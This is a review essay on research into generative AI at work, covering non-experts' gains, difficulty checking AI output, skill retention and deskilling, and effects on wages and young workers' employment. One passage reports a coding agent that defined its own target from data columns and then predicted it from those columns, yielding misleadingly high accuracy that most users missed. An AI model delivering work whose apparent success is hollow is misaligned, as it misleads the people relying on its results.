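AI also made wrong answers more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer marked each recommendation for clarity and reasoning. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. AI raised their marks by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, which put them above the 6.0 average for correct recommendations written without AI.

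### Skill in using AI

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that how much people gain from AI depends mainly on how well they use it. They call this ability "AI interaction competence". It means writing precise prompts, checking and filtering the output, and improving the result over several exchanges.

Researchers recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to learn how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work. After a 15-question test, the students studied alone for at least three hours a day for three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. They then sat a 28-question exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

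ChatGPT did not help students with high grades detectably more than students with low grades, and prior knowledge made no clear difference either. But students with high AI interaction competence gained significantly more than those with low competence, so beginners could gain a lot if they were good at using AI. Anand and Idan say that students with low competence gained little or even did worse, but they do not report average gains for either group, so the size of the gap is unclear.

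It is also unclear what they measured as AI interaction competence. In one place they list it among the things students assessed for themselves in a survey. In another they say it was inferred from behaviour, not self-assessed, and they describe no test of it. The students were also learning about language models, which may have been easier for those who were good at using them. Dropout was uneven too, with 20 students leaving the group without ChatGPT and 9 leaving the group with it.

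Another part of the experiment suggests that some of the beginners did not know what to ask ChatGPT about. The researchers gave one group of beginners with ChatGPT a list of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT but no list, and their scores were less spread out. Another group had to study for an extra hour a day and averaged 37%. The benefit of the list could be due to chance, but if it is real, the beginners needed this small amount of subject knowledge more than they needed extra time.

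Candelon and Bojinov say that IG's technology specialists were highly capable with AI tools but did poorly because they did not know the fundamentals of marketing. This explanation overlaps with the one based on AI interaction competence, which includes checking the AI's output. People can rarely do that well in a field they know nothing about. General habits such as asking for sources or breaking up a problem can help an outsider, but a developer can't use them to judge whether an article is too short.

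### Checking work one could not do

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company face this problem with a much newer AI. The designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists had 30 minutes to complete a data science assignment that the company had used in hiring, with help from a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

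The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute, for example by treating a sharp drop in someone's number of meetings as a sign that they were about to leave.

On its own, the agent used certain columns of the data to make up a rule for who counted as leaving, then used the same columns to predict who would leave. The model seemed to be at least 90% accurate, but only because it was predicting the agent's own rule, so its accuracy was not evidence that anyone could predict real departures.

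Fifteen people produced a model, and 11 of them did not notice that theirs had this flaw. By their own ratings of their experience and confidence, seven of the 11 were novices in data science and four were experts. Only two participants noticed the flaw or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

The novices tried to check their work. One designer asked the agent whether the work met all the requirements, and a software engineer had agents criticise one another. Both handed in everything the assignment asked for but missed the flaw. Another designer kept reading the agent's output even though she did not understand it and could not "really pick out issues".

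Expertise helped only those who stayed involved. On questions about the data and their own model, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. People who understood their work better finished only about 30% of the assignment, compared with 76% for the rest. The real applicants had several days, so people with more time might be able to both understand the work and finish it. With 20 participants from one company, these figures are rough.

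The participants also looked for mistakes in a plan and an analysis without using AI. Most mistakes that were visible in the text were caught by more than half of them, but almost nobody caught the ones that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. All 20 people missed a passage that discussed what a negative relationship would mean when the figures showed almost no relationship. Checking is difficult even for people who know the field, so an employer cannot assume that a specialist's review will catch everything.

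AI can also make people less aware that they need to check. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end, although the work was no better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people answered questions designed to prompt an intuitive but wrong answer. When the AI's advice was faulty, people who could consult it did worse than people without AI, but consulting it made them more confident.

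*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for being accurate. The researchers had picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect may be different with an AI that is usually right. At work, a manager who hears "I don't know how to do this" can find someone else, but an outsider with AI may hand in a wrong answer instead of saying so.

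### What better models can fix

Better models can do more tasks by themselves. A current model might well find the details in the interview notes that GPT-4 missed in 2023, and "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" expected tasks to cross the frontier in this way. The wall at IG would also disappear if the AI could write an article as good as a web analyst's and the developers didn't edit it, but the developers would then be adding nothing.

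People might not leave the AI's work unchanged. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models of varying ability. Experienced professionals marked the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged about 3.5. Without human help, the weakest models scored about the same and the best scored above 6.

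People working with AI produced work that averaged about 4.35 for quality, whichever model they used. They improved the output of weak models but made the output of the strongest models worse. Better models still saved them time, about 8% for each year of progress.

Merali suggests that people aim for a certain standard and stop when they reach it. They may also have trouble recognising work that is better than their own, which would explain why they spoil it. The people in this experiment knew their field, so outsiders might do worse. But the result may not apply to agents. Merali's participants used a chat window with few tools and had to turn the AI's text into finished work, while an agent can deliver the finished work, which leaves people fewer chances to spoil it.

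A good model also needs the right information. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised) describes a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Those with AI were no better than those without it at choosing what care to seek, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, although the models did well alone. This was partly because people gave the AI incomplete information. A model that asks better questions could fix some of this but not all of it, because a person who does not know that a symptom matters may not think to mention it.

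Better AI models will also make fewer mistakes, and a newer agent may well avoid the flaw in the model of departing employees. These improvements help outsiders most when they can test the result without having the skill. Anyone can see whether an app opens, and a bookkeeper who cannot program can compare a program's total with a bank statement.

Where no such test exists, an outsider has to trust the AI or find someone who can check its work. A second AI may catch some mistakes, but if the two disagree, the outsider has little basis for choosing between them. If a better model is wrong once in 100 analyses instead of once in 10, the outsider can reasonably trust it more often, but still cannot tell which analysis is wrong.

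## Whether the skill remains when the AI is taken away

A worker who cannot do a task alone might learn to do it by completing it many times with AI. If so, an employer could safely promote people for work they did with AI. Otherwise, someone may reach a senior job with a record of good work but little more ability than they started with.

To test whether the skill remains, researchers have some people do a task with AI and others do the same task without it, then test everyone without AI. The useful comparison is between the two groups' results on that test, because the people who worked without AI may have learned more from the task. A drop in the AI users' own performance proves little, since almost anyone does worse after losing a useful tool.

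### Workers who kept part of the gain

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant. The staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies based on each chat, and staff could ignore them.

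With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled resolved about a third more, while the best worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. New staff who had the assistant from the start also improved faster, going from around 1.8 resolved problems an hour to 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

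The staff might only have been getting better at using the assistant, but occasional outages, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, made it possible to see how they worked without it. During these outages, staff who had used it for a month were hardly faster than before they got it. Staff who had used it for three months were faster, even without its help. This improvement appeared only among people who had often followed its suggestions from the beginning, not among those who had mostly ignored them.

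The outages are fair evidence that staff learned something, but they don't reliably show how much. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, and the researchers knew how long each chat lasted during an outage but not whether it solved the customer's problem. Chats during outages were 15 to 25% shorter than before the assistant was introduced, compared with 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. Staff are unlikely to have worked better without it, so customers who wrote in during outages may have had easier problems.

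A newer workplace study randomly assigned access to AI. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, along with training in its use. According to The Signal, a newsletter about AI, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part. Access to the tool raised the quality of lawyers' work by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days. On a final test without AI, the lawyers who had used it still scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others.

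However, although junior lawyers improved most while they had the tool, senior lawyers had the clearest advantage without it, at 0.45 standard deviations. Among juniors, AI led to more good results and more poor ones. A firm deciding which junior to promote would therefore learn little from their work with AI, since it improved the work of both those who learned a lot and those who learned nothing. Some of the lasting benefit may have come from the training rather than the tool. Staff from Google, which sells AI, helped to run the trial.

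### Programmers who finished the task but learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

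The programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They were not clearly faster on average, but they all finished, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second program. Anyone who judged the groups by their finished programs would have been wrong about which one understood Trio better.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it worked to get past them. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the gap.

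They also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked it questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
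| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Still, the first and last rows show how little an employer can tell about a worker's skill from the finished code. Both groups had the AI write the code, but they differed in what they asked it next. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it in made no noticeable difference to the quiz scores.

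The experiment lasted about an hour. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who expected to use it for years. Those who used AI might also have caught up later. But Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant in the experiment, because agents need even less from the user. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, but Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result.

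An experiment in schools had a similar result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test without the chatbot. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as students who had practised alone.

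In the BCG experiment, by contrast, consultants who had used ChatGPT did no worse on a test without AI than those who had worked without it. One possible reason is that many of the BCG consultants without AI got stuck early, while most of the programmers without AI finished. People lose little by letting AI do a task if they would have learned little by attempting it alone, but they lose more if they could have struggled through it.

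### Whether people lose skills they already have

Workers who already have a skill might lose it through lack of practice. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. The AI, which is not generative, marks suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

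A fall of that size would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers observed ordinary practice and did not randomly assign the use of AI. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection may vary with the season. The study covered 1,443 procedures in one country, and the review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

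A larger Norwegian study has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
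|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but what remained almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The three doctors, out of seven, who had the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. On this evidence, AI helped the doctors while they had it and made no lasting difference either way.

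The Norwegian result weakens the case that AI erodes doctors' skill but does not refute it. The margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors also worked in clinics that were still using AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If a few weeks of practice restore a lost skill, the loss might not show up in an average over several months without AI.

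*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports on radiotherapy staff who had used AI to plan patients' treatment. About six months after the AI arrived, they felt slower when they had to plan without it. The evidence comes from interviews with staff and an informal exercise with a couple of them, and slower planning is not necessarily worse.

No one knows how common such losses of skill are across the workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data now collected on AI at work mostly show how people use the skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether new workers are acquiring skills.

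### Why some people learn and others don't

The support staff who followed the AI most learned the most, while the programmers who handed everything to it learned little. The difference may lie in what the AI gave them. Its suggestions showed support staff how to answer a customer, which was the skill they needed. They saw how each customer reacted, then used the same approach on the next one. The programmers received a finished program, which they did not have to understand.

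The support staff also kept practising without help, because the assistant offered no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats even when it was working normally. They had months to practise on similar problems, while the programmers had two short tasks.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that a single session with AI can help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students averaged about 7 percentage points more than the others, who got 56% right. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, but this smaller difference could be due to chance.

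Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays than students without AI, but did no better than them a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent more of it reading and less of it writing. At work, people may use the time AI saves to start the next task, and Contractor and Reyes warn that AI could then reduce learning overall.

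Effort also mattered in an experiment with a more work-like task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents and answer an email from their boss about a business problem. People with more education did better by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it.

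Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, but still trailed more educated AI users by 0.20. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the email whether or not they put in much effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. Because the questions were about the problem they had just tackled, the experiment shows that people understood their own answer, but not whether they could solve a different problem alone.

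The structure of the work may help too. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested law students who used AI in the early stages of a project and then had to continue without it. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the students had better results even after losing the AI. But the researchers had broken the project into small steps and told the students how to use AI, which a busy partner at a law firm would rarely do. In a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers said this structure may be one reason the students learned, and advised lawyers to use AI only for narrow, well-defined parts of a project.

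People also need to know enough to learn from what the AI gives them. That could explain why senior patent lawyers kept their gains more reliably than juniors. A senior lawyer who sees an unexpected change to a claim can compare it with hundreds of earlier claims and work out the reason. A junior may accept the change and remember nothing about it. IG's developers had the same difficulty with marketing prose, but here it affects what people learn as well as what they produce.

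Most of the 13 junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned faster but less deeply with AI than they would have through reading and trial and error. One called AI a tutor that adapts its answers to the person asking. The programmers could not know how good they would have become without AI, so their accounts are better evidence of how they work than of any skill they have lost.

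### When an employer needs the unaided skill

Few employers mind that their accountants would be slow at long division without a calculator. A calculator gives the right answer if the user enters the right numbers, and a rough estimate will expose most slips. Calculators are also cheap, and another is nearly always nearby. The accountant still decides what to add up and what the total means. Shen and Tamkin make a similar point about accounting software, which let professionals spend less time on calculations and more on tax strategy but left them responsible for mistakes.

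The comparison works when people can check the AI's result without having the skill, as a bookkeeper can check a program's total. It works less well when the AI also chooses the method. If a consultant asks for a forecast, the AI may choose the data and assumptions as well as do the arithmetic, and the consultant has to understand those choices to know whether the forecast makes sense.

It also matters which part of a skill the worker lacks. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct small mistakes in how code is written. They tested whether people could find faults and understand the ideas behind the library, because those abilities are harder to do without if the AI gets something wrong. An employer could reasonably ignore whether a programmer remembers commands and still care a great deal about those abilities.

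An outage is the simplest case in which a worker needs unaided skill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes how a failure at Cloudflare, a company that helps run many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services in November 2025. For most office work, outages are a weak reason to insist on unaided skill, because a report can usually wait a few hours or the worker can switch to another AI. They are a much stronger reason in a hospital, or in any job where someone needs an answer immediately.

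Unfamiliar cases are a more common problem. The customer-service assistant made no suggestions when it had too few past examples, so staff had to handle some of the rarest problems alone. A general chatbot will usually answer anyway. If a tax rule changed last week, or a client has an arrangement that nobody has written down, the chatbot's answer may be wrong but look as good as any other, and the worker has to know enough to doubt it.

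A worker's own skill matters more after promotion, because senior staff spend more of their time checking other people's work. A programmer who becomes a team leader may write less code but has to decide whether the team's code, much of which will have come from AI, is safe to use. In nearly all the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use*, juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, but they still asked about business rules and how to design the system. A team leader who had depended on AI for those decisions would have little to add when juniors came for help.

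Employers can preserve some of these skills by having staff do part of their work without AI. One of the radiotherapy doctors already does this by choice: "I run at least one plan a week without the AI." That costs the hospital little, but a firm would pay more to have a junior analyst spend two days on something an agent can finish in minutes.

A firm may also be reluctant to pay for skill that its staff can take elsewhere. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's argument that a firm gets nothing back for training that makes a worker more valuable to every employer, because it has to raise the worker's pay or lose them to a competitor. Skill at working without AI is often valuable to other employers too. The firm needs some people who can take over when the AI fails, but as failures become rarer, it has less reason to pay for everyone to stay in practice.

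## What happens to the value of a skill when more people can do the task

Employers pay specialists more partly because few other people can do their work. If AI lets a marketing manager produce a usable analysis of sales records, data analysts face more competition for that work. The value of their skill then depends on how employers, customers and other workers respond, and experiments on individual workers cannot measure those responses.

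AI lowers the skill a task requires, so more people can offer to do it and its price tends to fall. Customers then buy more of it, and whether the work supports more people or fewer depends on how much more they buy. Suppose a firm buys ten analyses a year at £1,000 each, and AI halves the price. If the firm now orders 30, it spends £15,000 instead of £10,000, and analysts as a group earn more. If it orders 12, it spends £6,000 and they earn less.

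But most jobs contain many tasks, and AI rarely changes all of them at once. Pay also depends on whether AI removes the expert tasks or the routine ones.

### Losing the expert tasks or the routine ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains how the same kind of automation can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. It assumes that workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks machines do not. Automating the expert tasks therefore lets less expert people enter the occupation, which lowers pay and raises employment. Automating the routine tasks leaves work that demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

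In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks (who keep track of a firm's stock) both did a lot of routine checking and calculating. Computers then took over much of this work. That left accounting clerks with problems and decisions that required training. But for inventory clerks, the checking and calculating had been the expert part of the job, and without it they mostly counted, weighed and shelved stock, which almost anyone can learn to do.

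| Occupation | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' average pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled. According to Autor and Thompson, the less expert accounting clerks no longer qualified for the work, so the rise in the average does not mean that each clerk's pay rose by 39%.

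To test the idea on other occupations, they measured the expertise in a task by the vocabulary used to describe it. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and tends to appear in only one field. A task description that mentions catheters, for example, would score higher than one about boxes and customers. They compared official American descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained, then looked at pay and employment in 303 occupations.

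Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained routine ones, and rose in those that gained expert tasks or lost routine ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. Separately, occupations whose number of tasks grew also gained jobs, as they would if demand for their work had grown.

Counting unusual words is a crude way to measure expertise, though the scores predict which occupations pay more. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may instead have fallen because computers made clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's work grows by more than its price falls.

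### When AI makes the expert task easier

In this history, machines took over tasks completely. With generative AI, a person often still does the task but needs less training for it. Hosseini and Lichtinger extend the model to cover both cases in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026; earlier titled *Generative AI, Expertise, and Effective Labor Supply*).

Researchers used GPT-5.2 to rate the expertise required by 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations, then to rate the tasks again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks in the second-highest expertise category, which typically takes a year of training, fell from 30% to 8%. In the average occupation, the pool of people able to do the job grew by an amount equal to 11% of the whole workforce.

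The pool grew by very different amounts across occupations, even when AI could take over a similar share of tasks. AI could do some of university teaching assistants' expert tasks, such as grading and preparing course materials, and their pool grew by nearly 30% of the workforce. For aerospace engineers, it could mainly do documentation and record keeping, and the pool hardly grew. Engineering also requires so much expertise that few people fall just short of qualifying, so even a large cut in the training required would let in few newcomers.

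A larger pool pushes pay down, but AI also makes each worker more productive, which pushes it up. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a race between productivity and scarcity. For small changes, their formula for the proportional change in an occupation's pay comes to roughly

[(σ − 1)g − n] / (σ + ε).

Here g is the share of working time that AI saves, and n is the number of newly qualified people who take the job, divided by the number already in it. σ is how strongly demand for the work grows as its price falls, and ε is how strongly higher pay attracts workers who already qualify.

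Suppose AI saves 17% of working time, which is Hosseini and Lichtinger's average, and newcomers add 30% to the workforce. If σ is 5 and ε is 1, pay rises by about 6%. If σ is 2 and ε is still 1, pay falls by about 4%. Whether pay rises or falls in this example depends on σ, which measures how much more of the work customers want when its price falls.

In a simulation of the whole American labour market, lower entry requirements alone reduced pay inequality between occupations because newcomers competed with people in well-paid jobs. But AI saved the most time in occupations that already paid well. This had a larger effect, so inequality rose overall. The simulation set σ at 5, which gives productivity a lot of weight.

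These results depend on an AI model's ratings of how much AI helps. Other models gave similar ratings of the expertise that tasks require without AI, but this agreement does not show that any of them can predict what an untrained person can do with AI. Even with AI, IG's developers wrote worse articles than the marketing staff. AI also cannot give anyone a licence to practise law or medicine. Hosseini and Lichtinger urge caution about the ratings, and they leave out any new tasks that AI might create.

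Advertised pay is one way to check the theory. Klein Teeselink and Carey examined hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Pay rose where AI could do the routine parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork. It fell where AI could do the specialised parts, as with some junior software engineers. In describing the second result, Hosseini and Lichtinger say only that pay did not rise.

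AI can also affect two people in the same occupation differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that when AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more. If AI takes over programming, an analyst who is good with clients but slow at programming may gain, while a brilliant programmer who dislikes meetings may lose. Their model projects that workers whose jobs are moderately exposed to AI will gain on average and those whose jobs are highly exposed will lose, though outcomes vary widely within each occupation.

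### What schooling used to supply

Employers often pay educated staff more because they expect better work from them. The Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues tested how much of that advantage in work quality remains when everyone has AI. Studies within one firm, such as the study of customer-support workers, cannot measure this well because the employer has already selected the staff.

The participants were 25 to 45 years old. The less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of a further course, if any. The more educated group had completed more than half of one. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and their reply had to explain a problem and propose a solution. Those with AI used an assistant running GPT-4.1, which already had access to the report attached to the email.

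The table gives average scores, weighted two-thirds for content and one-third for writing. Scores are measured in standard deviations above the average of the less educated group without AI.

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people, and what remained could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it. An employer who gave AI to both groups would have little reason to pay extra for education if the job consisted only of tasks like this one.

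On this task, AI substituted for much of the skill people had gained from schooling, such as finding the cause of a problem in a set of documents and explaining it clearly. It may also have made some participants unnecessary. Of those who used the assistant, 64% copied its text in full. Comparing people with and without AI cannot show what the users added to the assistant's work.

They probably added something, since only 13% of the less educated people with AI and 21% of the more educated scored close to full marks. The more educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were less likely to copy its whole answer. These differences might explain the small remaining gap, but more of the educated users had also used AI before.

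The researchers deliberately chose a task that required no industry-specific knowledge. The experiment is therefore evidence about general education, and much weaker evidence about whether AI can replace the training of an accountant or an engineer.

### Whether employers have hired less-qualified people

A person who can do specialist work with AI still needs someone to hire them for it. Employers seem to have done so in one study that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite. Using Brazilian records of registered software, de Souza (2026) found that AI in production increased employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that used to require expertise.

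The same effect is harder to find in American offices. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed more than 9 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From late 2023, employers advertised less work that AI can do or speed up. About half of this decline came from hiring for different jobs, and about 40% from changing the tasks within similar jobs. Junior jobs changed in both ways.

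One might expect employers to advertise more AI-assisted work if they had been opening it to less-qualified people. But Wang and colleagues measured the tasks in each advertisement, not the qualifications, so an employer could have dropped a degree requirement without affecting their results.

Employers may be asking more of beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) collects figures showing that 35% of American entry-level job advertisements in 2026 asked for AI skills. On the job site Indeed, people with at least ten years' experience submitted 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026, more than any other group. This may reflect a weak job market more than AI, but beginners who have learned to use AI still have to compete with these experienced applicants.

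There is also little sign that people are changing occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. A job is more exposed if AI could help with more of its tasks. This is a rough test because it misses moves between two highly exposed jobs, which may include a move from marketing to data analysis.

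Such moves may also take time. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI reduces the average retraining needed to change occupation from 1.15 years to 0.89. In their simulation, pay takes about nine years to make 80% of its eventual adjustment. ChatGPT had been available for less than four years when Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data ended.

Freelance markets adjust faster because clients choose someone new for each project. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. They found that after the release of ChatGPT, in fields more exposed to AI, a freelancer's profile became a weaker predictor of demand from clients and their hourly rate became a stronger one. According to UCLA Anderson Review, clients in these fields now place less value on the credentials and reputations of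 experienced, more expensive freelancers.

This is consistent with clients believing that a cheaper freelancer with AI could do the job. Clients may also be doing the difficult part themselves with AI and hiring someone for the rest, or they may trust a polished profile less now that AI can write one.

Cheaper freelancers also have less work to compete for in some fields. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% on freelance websites in the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. Demand for AI-related work grew, but clients wanted fewer beginners in fields where AI complements people's skills. AI may help a translator with little training produce a good translation, but it may also let the client do without a translator.

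### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The number of young people working in the US occupations most exposed to AI has fallen. If AI were opening specialist work to beginners, it should be growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the others. The most exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others.

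Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. Entry has become harder, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts for jobs that lose their routine tasks, but the model also predicts higher pay.

Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where Claude users tend to hand whole tasks to the AI. In occupations where users tend to work through tasks with it, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI can now do much of the textbook work that employers used to give beginners, while experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

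AI may not be the main cause, however. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. It also cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research showing that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in these occupations fell at similar rates. If AI were mainly replacing junior workers, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen faster.

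Higher interest rates and a slump in technology companies could also explain some of the decline. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young people fell by about 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work that graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

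In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared recent employment in exposed jobs with employment in the same kinds of jobs after earlier recessions. In government data for 21 states, employment of young people in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. It fell by about 15% on the same measure after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, when generative AI cannot have been the cause. When employers cut back on hiring, people who have yet to find a job are affected first.

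In the earlier recessions, exposed industries also lost older workers, but in the recent decline they did not clearly do so. An ordinary downturn therefore explains the recent decline less completely, but this does not show that AI explains the rest. Meng and Chen also found a smaller gap in the government's household survey, and it almost disappeared when calculated differently.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that use generative AI with firms that don't, using data on 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an AI user if the firm advertised for staff to bring generative AI into the business. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning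 to hire fewer juniors anyway.

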